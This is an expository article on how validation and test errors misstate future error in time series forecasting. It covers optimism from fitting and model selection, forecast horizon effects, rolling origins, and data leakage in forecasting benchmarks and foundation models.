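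The first row is hard to reconcile with optimism as the main cause. The series are still in their random starting groups, and the adjusted Rand index is −0.001, as expected from chance. The algorithm has not yet used any validation error to move a series, so choosing groups cannot have lowered the validation error. Fitting cannot have lowered it much either, because each model has only 13 coefficients and about 1,280 rows of data. If choosing groups caused most of the difference between the two errors, that difference should start small and grow as the algorithm sorts the series, but it is largest in the first row and then falls by almost half.

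### Two changes at once

The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* lists two differences between a model's training errors and its forecast errors: the data they come from and the number of steps ahead. The simulation changes both at once. Its validation figure is the average one-step error inside the training period. Its test figure is the average error of recursive forecasts 1 to 24 steps ahead, and recursive errors grow with distance because shocks accumulate. The simulated processes stay the same, so change over time does not contribute to the gap.

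López-Oriona and colleagues did not separate the effect of forecast distance from the effect of optimism. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses the coefficients they published for their simulated processes. It finds the noise floor of each task, which is the error that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true coefficients. Such a forecaster has not fitted or selected a model, so any difference between the two noise floors comes from forecast distance alone.

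### The noise floor of a recursive forecast

For one-step forecasts with normally distributed shocks of variance 1, the noise floor is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798. For longer distances, the calculation needs to know how much of a shock is left after each step. These amounts are the moving-average weights, written $\psi_0, \psi_1, \psi_2$ and so on. A shock enters in full, so $\psi_0 = 1$. In a process with four lags and coefficients $\phi_1$ to $\phi_4$, each later weight follows from the four before it:

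$$\psi_j = \phi_1\psi_{j-1} + \phi_2\psi_{j-2} + \phi_3\psi_{j-3} + \phi_4\psi_{j-4}$$

Weights with a negative index are zero. Lancaster University's *Forecasting (prediction, extrapolation) using ARIMA models* gives the variance of the forecast error *k* steps ahead as

$$V_k = \sigma^2\left(1 + \psi_1^2 + \psi_2^2 + \dots + \psi_{k-1}^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The expected absolute error at that distance is $0.798\sqrt{V_k}$, and the noise floor of the whole test is the average of these values over all its steps.

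Here is the calculation for an invented process with four lags, two of which have coefficients of zero:

$$X_t = 0.4X_{t-1} + 0.3X_{t-4} + \varepsilon_t$$

| Steps ahead (*k*) | Weight added ($\psi_{k-1}$) | Variance ($V_k$) | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 1.160 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 1.186 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 1.190 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 0.326 | 1.296 | 0.908 |
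| 6 | 0.250 | 1.358 | 0.930 |
| 7 | 0.148 | 1.380 | 0.937 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 1.386 | 0.939 |

The weight rises again at the fifth step because the process depends on its value four steps earlier, so part of every shock returns. The last column averages 0.889, so a perfect model of this process would have an eight-step test error 11% above its one-step error.

### Checking the method on the four-lag simulation

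López-Oriona and colleagues also simulated three four-lag processes. They made the test segment twice as long as the number of lags, so these tests cover eight steps. With the published coefficients, the noise floors are 0.866, 0.883 and 0.971, and their mean is 0.907.

For series of 50 values or more, the reported test MAEs lie between 0.907 and 0.926. The lowest equals the multi-step noise floor to three decimals, and the highest is 2% above it. With that much data, the algorithm forecasts nearly as well as someone who knows the true processes and which one generated each series. The test errors are 14% to 16% above the one-step noise floor of 0.798, almost entirely because the forecasts run up to eight steps ahead.

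For short series of 20 values, by contrast, the test MAE is between 0.942 and 1.043, which is 4% to 15% above the noise floor. Here, imprecise coefficients and series placed in the wrong groups do increase the test error. Both problems are plausible, since each series gives at most 16 rows with four lags.

An excess over the noise floor measures how much worse the forecasts are than the best possible ones. It differs from optimism, which also includes the amount by which fitting and choosing push the validation error down. The excess can still help locate optimism, because validation error also becomes too low when coefficients are noisy and group membership is doubtful.

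### The twelve-lag result

With 12 lags, the weights follow the same rule using the previous 12 weights, and the average runs over 24 steps. The noise floors are about 1.375, 1.015 and 1.015, with a mean of 1.135. More than half of the rise above 0.798 comes from the process with the 1.375 floor.

Forecast distance alone would produce a gap of 0.337 between test and validation error, which is the difference between the two mean noise floors. At the eighth iteration, the published gap is slightly smaller, at 0.333. The test error of 1.133 is also slightly below the noise floor of 1.135, which no method can beat on average. The most likely explanation is chance, since so few runs reached that iteration.

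A figure of 1.148 is a better guide to the final test error. It is the average that López-Oriona and colleagues report for the same design over 200 runs, with each run counted at its end. The errors then add up like this:

| Error | MAE |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, on the fitted values (expected, with correct groups) | 0.794 |
| One step ahead, with true coefficients | 0.798 |
| Steps 1 to 24, with true coefficients | 1.135 |
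| Steps 1 to 24, test average over 200 runs | 1.148 |

The error rises by 0.354 from top to bottom, and 0.337 of that rise (95%) comes from switching from one-step forecasts to forecasts of up to 24 steps.

The formula for fitting optimism gives an expected one-step MAE of 0.794 on the fitted values and 0.802 on new ones, so fitting accounts for about 0.01 of the gap. The validation MAE of 0.800 in the last row is therefore nearly right as an estimate of future one-step error, but far too low for forecasts up to 24 steps ahead.

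Choosing the model with the lowest validation error probably adds very little optimism in this simulation, because the three processes are so different. A model fitted to a random mixture of them has a one-step MAE of 1.354, compared with about 0.80 for a model fitted to the right series. A model fitted to another group's series should usually do at least as badly as the mixture model. With 64 validation errors, chance would typically shift the difference between two models' MAEs by about 0.15 if successive errors are roughly independent. A wrong model would then need a shift of more than three standard deviations to win, and the lowest of several validation errors is hardly biased when the best model wins so clearly. Real product series may be much harder to tell apart, and choosing can then matter far more.

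The difference is larger in the earlier rows because of mistakes in grouping. At the third iteration, the validation error is 0.046 above its noise floor, while the test error is 0.124 above its own. Errors in the coefficients can matter more when forecasting further ahead, so grouping mistakes raise the recursive test error more than the one-step validation error. This is a good reason to test recursively, but the effect doesn't come from using the same values twice.

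The warning about *J*/*n* remains sound, because it follows from how fitting and minimisation work and does not depend on this simulation. But the published difference, about a third of a bicycle if these were bicycle sales, comes mainly from the 24-step horizon of these three processes rather than from optimism. The ratio of 1.42 is therefore not a general correction for validation error. If a shop that only forecasts next month multiplied its validation error by 1.42, the result would be far too high.

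### Using the same horizon on both sides

The simplest way to isolate optimism is to keep the forecasting task the same and change only the data. After fixing the groups and the models, the experimenter would forecast each held-back value one step ahead, using the true values before it as inputs. The experimenter could also run recursive 24-step forecasts inside the retained period. Together with the published errors, that makes four measurements:

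| Forecasts | Retained values | Held-back values |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.800 (reported for iteration 8) | about 0.80 (calculated) |
| Steps 1 to 24, recursive | not reported | 1.148 (reported) |

The difference across a row is the optimism for one task, and the difference down a column is the effect of distance on one set of data. The published comparison runs diagonally, from 0.800 to 1.148, so it combines optimism with the effect of distance.

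The one-step fitting optimism of 0.008 is too small to detect in a single run, because the measured difference would vary by about 0.019 from run to run by chance. Averaging over 1,000 runs reduces this variation to about 0.0006, so the existing number of runs would be more than enough.

Shorter series would make the effect much easier to see. Five series of 20 values give a four-lag model at most 80 rows for its five coefficients. Even with correct groups, fitting alone would create a one-step difference of at least 0.05. Choosing the groups would probably add to this, since the algorithm assigns each series using at most 16 errors.

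### Splitting one process into several groups

Another design has no true groups. The experimenter generates all the series from a single process and still uses the algorithm to sort them into three groups. No grouping can be better than any other, so three models cannot forecast new values better on average than one model fitted to all the series, and any advantage they have in validation error is optimism.

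Patton and Weller (2019), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering*, studied the same problem for series grouped by their averages. An analyst who finds several groups may want to test whether all the series actually belong to one. A naive test forms the groups and compares their averages on the same data. Patton and Weller simulated such a test, meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and found false alarms in up to 100% of their simulations.

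For example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 series of 25 values each, all pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The series averages differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the analyst puts the higher half in one group and the lower half in the other, the group averages are about 0.16 and −0.16, a difference of 0.32. A test that does not account for how the groups were chosen uses a standard error of only 0.013, because each group has 12,500 values. The difference is about 25 times that, so the test almost always rejects the hypothesis that the series form a single group.

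Patton and Weller solve this by forming the groups on one part of each series and comparing them on another. They suggest using the first and second halves. In the example, a series that was high by luck in its first half is no more likely than any other to be high in its second, so the difference between the groups in the second half averages zero. If the groups are real and stable over time, the difference persists. They extend the test to groups that differ in their regression coefficients, which is closer to the forecasting case. The test assesses whether the groups differ, but does not measure how much a validation error understates future error.

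In the forecasting version, if the experimenter splits 60 series from one 12-lag process into three random groups of 20, the three fitted models differ only through noise in their coefficients. Assigning each series the best of the three would initially lower its validation MAE by roughly 0.01 through luck. Later iterations could enlarge this reduction, because the algorithm refits each model to series that happened to deviate in similar ways, and the models drift apart. Any increase would have to be measured by simulation.

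A forecaster can adapt this design to real data, where nobody knows the true groups, by fitting one global model to all the series and using it to generate artificial series of the same number and length, which then all follow a single process. If going from one group to three lowers *J*/*n* from 1.30 to 1.10 on the real series and from 1.30 to 1.25 on the artificial ones, luck could account for about a quarter of the apparent gain. The artificial series need to share shocks to the same extent as the real ones.

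## How far one test segment can be trusted

Fitting and choosing a model cannot artificially lower the error on a proper test segment, but that error comes from only one stretch of history. It will probably be too low for the months that follow if the bicycle shop's last three months were unusually calm, and too high if they were chaotic. These differences would average out over many possible histories, but the shop has only one to test on.

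### What a thousand series are worth

Errors in forecasts made from a single origin are correlated because a shock in the first month affects the errors at every later step. In the earlier example process, $X_t = 0.8X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, the errors four and five steps ahead have a correlation of 0.77. The average of the five absolute errors has a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.37 if the errors were independent, so the five errors estimate the average absolute error only slightly more precisely than two independent ones would.

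Adding more series helps less than it seems to, because a wet autumn affects bicycles, helmets and locks alike. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one series' test MAE over possible histories, and ρ the correlation between any two series. The variance of the sum over *n* series consists of *n* variances $s^2$ and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

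$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With *s* = 0.4, 1,000 series and ρ = 0.05, the bracket is 50.95 and the standard error is 0.09. Without the correlation it would be 0.013. Dividing *n* by the bracket gives the number of independent series that would be equally informative:

| Series | Standard error if independent | Standard error with ρ = 0.05 | Equivalent independent series |
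|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.125 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.090 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.090 | 20 |

Adding more series cannot bring the standard error below $s\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.089. Absolute errors can easily have a correlation of 0.05. For example, if two products' errors in the same month are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.24, their absolute errors have a correlation of about 0.05.

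Suppose the shop's validation error is 1.10 and its test error is 1.20. If the series were independent, the difference of 0.10 would be almost eight standard errors of the test result. Because the series are correlated, the difference is just over one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The forecaster can't detect this from the test results alone. A heatwave that raises every product's error raises the average but hardly changes the spread around it. In the example, if all series are equally hard to forecast, their test MAEs have a standard deviation of about 0.39 within one segment, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.012. The forecaster needs errors from several periods to see how much the average itself varies.

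### Moving the origin through the data

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a fixed origin gives only one forecast per series for each distance, and that the errors may reflect patterns found only in that period. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive cut-offs. With 60 months of data and forecasts up to three months ahead, the shop could proceed like this:

1. Take month 48 as the first origin. Run the whole procedure on months 1 to 48, including the grouping and the choice of lags.
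2. Forecast months 49 to 51 recursively and record the errors for each distance.
3. Move the origin to month 51, run the procedure again on months 1 to 51, and forecast months 52 to 54.
4. Do the same from months 54 and 57, then average the errors.

Test months become training data for later origins. Each forecast still uses only data from before its own origin, so there is no leakage. But if the shop chooses the lags only once, it has to use only the first 48 months, because choosing them with all 60 would let later values influence the forecasts that start from month 48.

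Suppose the average errors over all products in the four periods are 1.05, 1.20, 1.15 and 1.40. Their mean is 1.20 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the standard error is 0.07 if the periods are independent. This standard error reflects shared surprises, because an event such as a heatwave moves the whole average for its period. With only four values, though, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 0.97 to 1.43. Moving the origin one month at a time would give ten origins, but their forecasts would overlap, so they would provide less information than ten independent tests.

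A single period is also a poor basis for choosing a model. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten methods of estimating error to choose among 50 models for each of 3,111 series. They compared each chosen model with the one that performed best on the last 30% of the series. Choosing by a single held-out period typically gave an error 0.58% above the best model's, compared with 0.28% for the best methods. For the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, the figures were 2.25% and 1.19%. None of the ten methods picked the best model more than about one time in ten, but the difference in error was usually small because many of the models were almost equally good.

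Rolling the origin takes more computation because the grouping method needs a new search at each origin. Early origins also have higher errors because they leave less data for fitting. As the origin advances, the shop can keep all past data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest months to keep the amount constant (a rolling window). Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series. Dropping old data can help autoregressive machine-learning models, which otherwise give old and recent rows the same weight.

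The forecast distance has to stay the same as the origin moves. On one seasonal monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues tested the method that repeats the last known value. Its root mean squared error was 37.10 from a single fixed origin and 31.23 when they updated the forecast with each new observation, which shortened the distance.

### When the process itself changes

Even test results from many forecast origins can be misleading if the future differs from the past. If the standard deviation of the shocks in the example process grows from 1 to 1.5, the MAE rises by half, although the coefficient of 0.8 is still correct. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.7 instead, the one-step MAE of a forecaster who still uses 0.8 rises by only about 1%. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, makes the general point that parameter changes are neither necessary nor sufficient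 for a model's accuracy to change.

A test segment can only reveal changes that happened before it ended. If a competitor opens next door in January, a test on October to December will not show the effect. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that no way of dividing past data can account for an abrupt break that has not happened yet, and that even a rolling origin would then grossly underestimate the error. Gradual change is easier to handle because the last part of the series may already show it.

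For changes that have already occurred, the difficulty is telling them apart from overfitting. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used for fitting. They measure it by the surprise loss, which is the loss on a new observation minus the average loss over the fitting window. If $\overline{SL}$ is the average surprise loss over *n* forecasts and $\hat\sigma$ its estimated standard deviation, scaled by $\sqrt{n}$, the test statistic is

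$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}$$

At the 5% level, a test statistic above 1.645 indicates a breakdown, but fitting alone makes the surprise loss positive. The regression with 13 coefficients and 64 rows has an expected squared error 0.41 higher on new values than on its training rows, even if nothing changes. Suppose the average surprise loss over 36 forecasts is 0.60 and $\hat\sigma$ is 1.7. The statistic is then 2.1, which is above the threshold. Subtracting the 0.41 due to fitting from the average loss reduces the statistic to 0.7, which is below it.

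Giacomini and Rossi's test corrects for this effect. Their definition of overfitting covers the estimation of coefficients, so a forecaster who also used the same window to choose among many models could still mistake the optimism from that choice for a change in the data-generating process.

Giacomini and Rossi also show that when the forecaster fits and evaluates with the same loss function, only fairly large changes in the parameters cause a breakdown. The example above is consistent with this, since moving the coefficient by 0.1 barely affected the error. In forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, they found some evidence of a breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set monetary policy. They suggest using such links to predict when a model will break down again, which a test error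 alone cannot do.

### Comparing estimates with later errors

In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) simulated data sets of 100 to 3,000 observations that drifted steadily over ten seasons. They fitted linear models and random forests to the first eight seasons, estimated the models' errors in several ways, and compared these estimates with the true errors over the last two seasons.

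Shuffled cross-validation and rolling-origin evaluation both underestimated forecast error in most settings. Fitting on seven seasons and testing on the eighth gave a nearly unbiased estimate of the error just after the data ended, but the error then rose quickly. Leaving a one-season gap between the fitting and test data gave realistic estimates for somewhat later forecasts in many settings, although some were still too low.

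A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the average of a series rises by 0.2 each season, the noise has variance 1, and the forecaster always predicts the average of the training data. With plenty of observations per season, the mean squared errors are:

| | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| **Estimates from seasons 1 to 8** | |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 1.21 |
| Rolling origin, testing on seasons 2 to 8 in turn | 1.29 |
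| Fitting on seasons 1 to 7, testing on season 8 | 1.64 |
| Fitting on seasons 1 to 6, testing on season 8 | 1.81 |
| **Actual error of the model fitted to seasons 1 to 8** | |
| End of season 8 | 1.64 |
| Middle of season 9 | 1.81 |
| End of season 10 | 2.44 |

The rolling-origin estimate is too low because it includes early forecasts made from only one or two seasons of data. The average of those seasons is close to the next one, but the average of eight seasons is far behind the ninth. When Hornung and colleagues simulated little or no drift, rolling-origin estimates were too high instead, because the early models were fitted to so little data. A forecaster can reduce both problems by starting from a later origin.

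In these simulations, testing on the last season gave more variable error estimates than the other methods, especially with few observations. Hornung and colleagues still found its estimates much closer to the true errors, because the bias of the other methods was larger than the extra noise. The one exception was that cross-validation did not underestimate the error of linear models when only the inputs drifted and their true effects were linear. It still underestimated the error of random forests in that case, because they cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data.

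Results on real series are more mixed. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 series of half-hourly, hourly and daily values, such as water consumption and air quality. They made each estimate from the first 70% of a series, then refitted the model to that 70% and measured its error on the rest. Cross-validation tended to understate the later error, while methods that always tested on data later than the training data tended to overstate it. Holding out several randomly chosen periods, each after its own training data, gave the most accurate estimates overall. Shuffled cross-validation was the most accurate method on the 31 stationary series but among the least accurate on the other 31.

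When the same researchers extended the comparison to 174 series, most methods overstated the error, including cross-validation with blocks of consecutive observations, but shuffled cross-validation still tended to understate it. Similarly, in the 2026 comparison for global models, estimates from data split by time were too low only about one time in three.

Much of the overstatement probably comes from training on less data. With a single held-out period, Cerqueira and colleagues trained the model on 49% of the series (70% of the first 70%), but the model whose error they were estimating was trained on 70%. They also estimated each learning method's error separately instead of reporting the lowest of many estimates, so their results do not include the optimism that comes from choosing the lowest.

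### When validation error is not too low

Holding out data for validation leaves less for training, which raises the validation error and can cancel the optimism from choosing the best model. The regression with 13 coefficients has an expected MAE of 0.88 on new values when fitted to all 64 rows of a single series, and 0.95 when fitted to 32 rows with the other 32 kept for validation. Picking the best of ten similar models lowered the validation error by 0.06 in the earlier example, so the two effects almost cancel. For a global model of 20 such series, halving the data raises the expected MAE by less than 0.01, so choosing separately for each series would leave nearly the full 0.06 of optimism. Users of the grouping method can therefore expect less of this offset than users of local models.

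With only two or three candidates, or one clearly better than the rest, the smaller training set can easily outweigh the optimism from choosing.

The validation period may also have been unusually hard. Suppose the average validation and test errors each have a standard error of 0.09 because of shared surprises, and selection makes the validation error 0.06 too low. If the two periods are independent, the validation error will still be higher than the test error in about a third of cases. Seeing this once therefore doesn't show that the validation error is free of optimism.

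### The case against holding data back

Some econometricians, including Inoue and Kilian and later Diebold, object that holding data back wastes information. Suppose two models differ by 0.06 in their true MAE, and the monthly difference between their absolute errors has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 120 independent months of data, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the better model 71% of the time if it used every month, but only 25% of the time if it used just the last 24. The forecaster also has to test models fitted to fewer observations than the final model will be. If the process is stable and a formula can remove the optimism from fitting, holding out a test segment seems to sacrifice a lot of information for little benefit.

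This objection is strong when the forecaster is comparing a few simple models of a stable process. It is weaker for a method that sorts series into groups and tries many settings, because the forecaster has no formula to correct for the optimism of the whole search. The 71% figure is based on the assumption that such a correction exists.

Full-sample and out-of-sample tests can also answer different questions. Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, cites Diebold for the point that full-sample tests have more power where they apply. But those tests compare models at their true, unknown coefficients. A shop has to forecast with coefficients estimated from a limited number of months, and estimation error can make a larger model forecast worse than a smaller one even when the larger model is closer to the truth. Staněk notes that full-sample methods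 cannot test how accurately a model forecasts with estimated coefficients.

Staněk also compared two ways of choosing between a pair of automatic forecasting methods for each of the 100,000 series in the M4 competition. Akaike's information criterion, which uses the training fit with a penalty for each coefficient, picked the better method for 51.2% of the series. Rolling-origin evaluation picked it for 55.8%. The average percentage error was 6.58 with the criterion and 6.46 with the rolling origin, and always choosing correctly would have given 6.05. Staněk suggests that the criterion did worse because many of the series were not stationary, and because it is designed for squared errors while the competition used percentage errors. The comparison therefore does not refute the objection for stable series, but few series in the competition were stable.

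Staněk's proposal, published as a working paper by the Prague institute CERGE-EI, keeps the test segment and uses training errors to reduce the noise in its error estimate. If unusual shocks made the last months hard to forecast, a model fitted to data that include those months will also have large errors there. The forecaster can use these errors to estimate how much the shocks raised the test error.

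In Staněk's example with 20 observations, the forecaster fits the model to periods 1 to 16 and tests it on periods 17 to 20. The forecaster then fits it again to periods 5 to 20. Suppose the test error is 1.50. The refitted model has an average training error of 1.30 over its last four periods, while the original model had 0.90 over its own last four. If the training errors show no other differences, the estimate is

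$$1.50 - 0.79 \times (1.30 - 0.90) = 1.18$$

The 0.79 comes from weights that Staněk calculates to minimize the variance. The adjustment adds no bias if the process is stationary, because fitting makes both training errors too low by the same amount on average, and this cancels in the difference.

In simulations of a process with one lag, the adjusted estimate had about 0.4 times the variance of the ordinary test error when the test segment was a third of the data, and about 0.1 times when it was a tenth. The gains on the M4 series were smaller. The mean squared difference between the estimated error and the error on later data fell by 13.0% for automatic exponential smoothing and by 10.6% for automatic ARIMA models, a standard family that includes autoregressions. Part of that difference is noise in the later errors, which no estimate could remove. Staněk's rough calculation is that the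 real improvement is about twice as large. The adjustment hardly helped in choosing between the two methods, raising the share of correct choices from 55.8% to 56.1%.

The same idea could in principle remove part of a shock that affects all series at once, since a heatwave would raise the training errors too. Staněk tested it on models of single series, so the benefit for a grouping method is uncertain. The forecaster would also have to rerun the entire grouping procedure on the second window, because the cancellation requires the same procedure on both windows.

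The adjustment is riskier when the process has recently changed. If errors were larger in the last four periods because a competitor had opened, the adjustment would remove most of the increase as if it were chance, giving 1.18, although 1.50 would be a better guide to the coming months. The adjustment improved the estimates for the M4 series even though most of them had trends, but a steady trend that the model can follow is different from a sudden break. A forecaster who suspects a recent break should therefore report the unadjusted test error.

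## What happens when the test segment is used to choose

A test segment gives an error free of optimistic bias only if no choice depends on that segment. If the bicycle shop compares several settings by their test errors and keeps the best one, the test months become a validation period. The lowest error then understates future error on average, because it is partly due to luck.

*Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* contains a procedure of this kind. Algorithm 1 needs the number of groups *K* and the number of lags *l* in advance, and Algorithm 2 chooses them:

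1. Hold back the last *h* values of every series.
2. Run Algorithm 1 on the retained values for each pair of *K* and *l* on a list.
3. Forecast the held-back values with each result and average the errors.
4. Keep the pair with the lowest average.

Choosing by the error on the held-back values is better than choosing by *J*/*n*, the average validation error after grouping, which tends to fall with every extra group. The held-back values play no part in forming the groups, so an extra group lowers the error on them only by improving the forecasts or by chance. It becomes a problem when the forecaster also quotes the winning pair's error as the accuracy to expect.

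Suppose the shop holds back six months and uses the first three to choose. It refits the models before each half and forecasts from the month before that half begins, so both halves cover the same forecast distances. These are invented average errors:

| Setting | MAE, first three months | MAE, last three months |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1, *l* = 2 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| *K* = 2, *l* = 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
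| *K* = 2, *l* = 3 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| *K* = 3, *l* = 3 | 1.19 | 1.23 |

The shop chooses two groups and three lags, and should report an error of 1.26 rather than 1.14. If it then switches to three groups because they did better in the last column, 1.23 has been chosen as the lowest of four errors, just as 1.14 was, and the shop needs new months for a test.

### Half to choose, half to report

When López-Oriona and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on simulated series, they held back eight values of each series. They chose *K* and *l* by the error on the first four and measured the accuracy of the chosen pair on the last four. The choice therefore did not bias the reported error downward.

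The series came from three processes with four lags each, so the true pair was *K* = 3 and *l* = 4. Algorithm 2 chose this pair in 37% of 200 runs. In another 55%, it chose the right number of lags but too many groups.

Using too many groups reduces accuracy only slightly. A fourth model usually splits one of the three true groups in two, and the series in each half still come from a single process, though each model has fewer rows to learn from. With only two groups, one model has to forecast series from two different processes, which raises the error much more. We can therefore easily rule out two groups from forecast errors, but can hardly distinguish three from four.

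If the goal is accurate forecasts, the simulation supports the advice in the abstract of the 2025 journal version to choose *K* by predictive accuracy. It gives much less support for using that method to learn how many processes generated the series.

### The best setting on the same five values

In the preprint's main comparison on real data, López-Oriona and colleagues held back the last five values of each series and forecast them with several grouping methods, using many values of *K* and *l*. They then reported each method's error at its best pair of *K* and *l*, measured on the same five values they had used to choose that pair.

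López-Oriona and colleagues ran no such search for the local models. They chose each one using only the retained values, by AICc, a version of Akaike's criterion for short series. The comparison therefore favours grouping over local models. It also favours grouping over a single global model, whose results appear in brackets, because a single model can vary only its lags.

Comparisons between grouping methods are much fairer, provided that every method could try the same settings, because each method's figure is then the lowest of the same number of errors. A method whose errors vary more between settings still has a small advantage, since its lowest error depends more on luck.

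The advantage over the local models may be small, because each method uses one choice for a whole collection of series. Suppose there are 1,000 series from the earlier example process with coefficient 0.8, five test values for each, and 24 equally good settings whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. The lowest average error would be about 1% too low if the series were independent, and about 7% too low if the chance differences between the settings' errors had a correlation of 0.05 between series.

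Luck in the choice could therefore explain much of the 4% fall in MASE on the monthly M1 series, but it could not plausibly explain the 74% fall in sMAPE.

López-Oriona and colleagues could have avoided the problem by running Algorithm 2 on the five values before the test segment and then using the test segment once. This would remove another five values from the data for fitting, which matters for short yearly series. An alternative that keeps those values is to publish the errors for all settings. If grouping beats the local models at nearly every *K* and *l*, the choice of setting cannot explain its advantage.

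### When many teams use the same test set

A benchmark is a published collection of series with fixed test periods, on which teams can compare their methods. Even if every team used the test values only once, the top-ranked method would be chosen for having the lowest of many test errors. In practice, teams know the earlier results and can keep changing a method until it beats those results.

Competitions reduce this risk by keeping the test values private. Meyer and colleagues note that the M competitions and Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, ask for forecasts of unpublished values. This protection ends once the organisers publish the values. Anyone who develops a method on the M1 or M3 series today can compare settings on test values that have been public for many years.

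Reusing a test set does not always do much harm. On Kaggle, participants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a separate part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Large test sets and similar submissions help explain such a result. With 10,000 independent cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions would appear only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than it is if the submissions' scores had a correlation of 0.9. Forecasters cannot count on the same protection, because series that end in the same month are exposed to the same unexpected events and so are not independent cases.

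Teams can also choose which data sets they report results on. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roque and others in which 46% of the models compared could have been made to look like the best by picking four suitable data sets. Neural networks were more sensitive to this choice than classical methods.

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) address this with a fixed set of 100 forecasting tasks and a check on how much each result depends on the choice of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the share on which one model beats another. They do this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of these shares lie above one half, the first model's lead does not depend on a few favourable tasks.

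The check does not detect tuning, because a model that developers had adjusted until it did well on most of the 100 tasks would also do well in most of the random draws.

### Test values in the training data of large models

A time series foundation model is a large forecasting model trained on many collections of series. Users can apply it to a new series without first fitting it to that series, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Even if the user holds out the test segment, the developers may already have trained the model on those values.

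Meyer and colleagues call it direct leakage when a training data set reappears as a test set. In indirect leakage, the model has trained on series that are related to the test data and cover the same period, as in the Madrid metro experiment.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 models published up to January 2026 to see how common direct leakage could be. Of the 401 data sets they found, only about 24 (6%) had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models, so only these could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22. A forecaster comparing just two models has more data sets to choose from, because they can use any that neither model was trained on.

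The overlap arises, for example, with records of Australian electricity demand, which were used to train Lag-Llama and Timer but also to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot. Comparing all four models on these records would be unsound because two were trained on them, even if each team's own test is sound.

Dataset names don't reliably show which datasets overlap. One collection of electricity records is called "Electricity" in some repositories and "ECL" in another. Two repositories include car-ride data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. Solar power data from Alabama are available in at least five frequencies, from every five minutes to weekly.

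Meyer and colleagues report cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. Because these are known failures, they do not show how large the effect is in a typical comparison.

Shchur and colleagues rely on disclosure. Anyone who submits a pretrained model to their benchmark must report, for each task, whether the model was trained on any part of that task's data set at the same frequency. They consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark, because there is no reliable way to tell from a finished model which series it was trained on.

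The rule covers the training part of each series as well as the test part. A model trained on a series' earlier values is no longer forecasting an unfamiliar series, even if the test values were not in its training data. But the rule does not count the same data at another frequency as leakage. Hourly electricity demand adds up to the daily totals, so a model trained on the hourly data could have an advantage on the daily version and still count as free of overlap. The question also leaves out related series from the same period, so indirect leakage can go unreported.

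### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

*TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform that accepts forecasts only before the first value to be forecast is known, so no model can have trained on the values it must forecast. The platform runs daily rounds for 186 energy series from Germany, Finland and the United States.

One of these rounds covers electricity load in Germany, measured every 15 minutes. At 8:00 UTC, the platform gives each participant the latest 1,000 values. Participants have until 8:14 to submit forecasts for the next day, and the platform rejects late submissions. After that day ends, it calculates the errors. It also archives the data as they stood at each moment, so later corrections do not change the record of what a model could have known.

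The deadline has to come before the value becomes known, which can be well before the time the value refers to. The platform's series include day-ahead electricity prices, which an auction fixes the day before delivery, so forecasts of these prices have to be made before the auction.

The platform's developers produced the published results for 2025 by running the models on more than 5,000 past rounds rather than live ones, with over 3.9 million values to forecast. They let each model enter only rounds from its release date onward. This rules out leakage through training, because a model released on 17 October cannot have trained on November's data. But people could still see the outcomes before deciding which models, settings and series to include.

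For example, the developers left out power generation from coal and gas because it has long stretches of zeros and occasional spikes that depend on weather and demand, which the models do not receive as inputs. That reason applies equally to all the models, but their ranking may not hold for such series.

*TS-Arena* ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a model gains points by having a lower error than another model in the same round. Chronos-2 came first with 1,289 points, followed by TiRex with 1,270 and Moirai 2 with 1,263. The best simple method, which repeats the values from the previous season, scored 922. On the usual Elo scale, Chronos-2 would beat the simple method in about 89% of rounds and would beat TiRex in about 53%.

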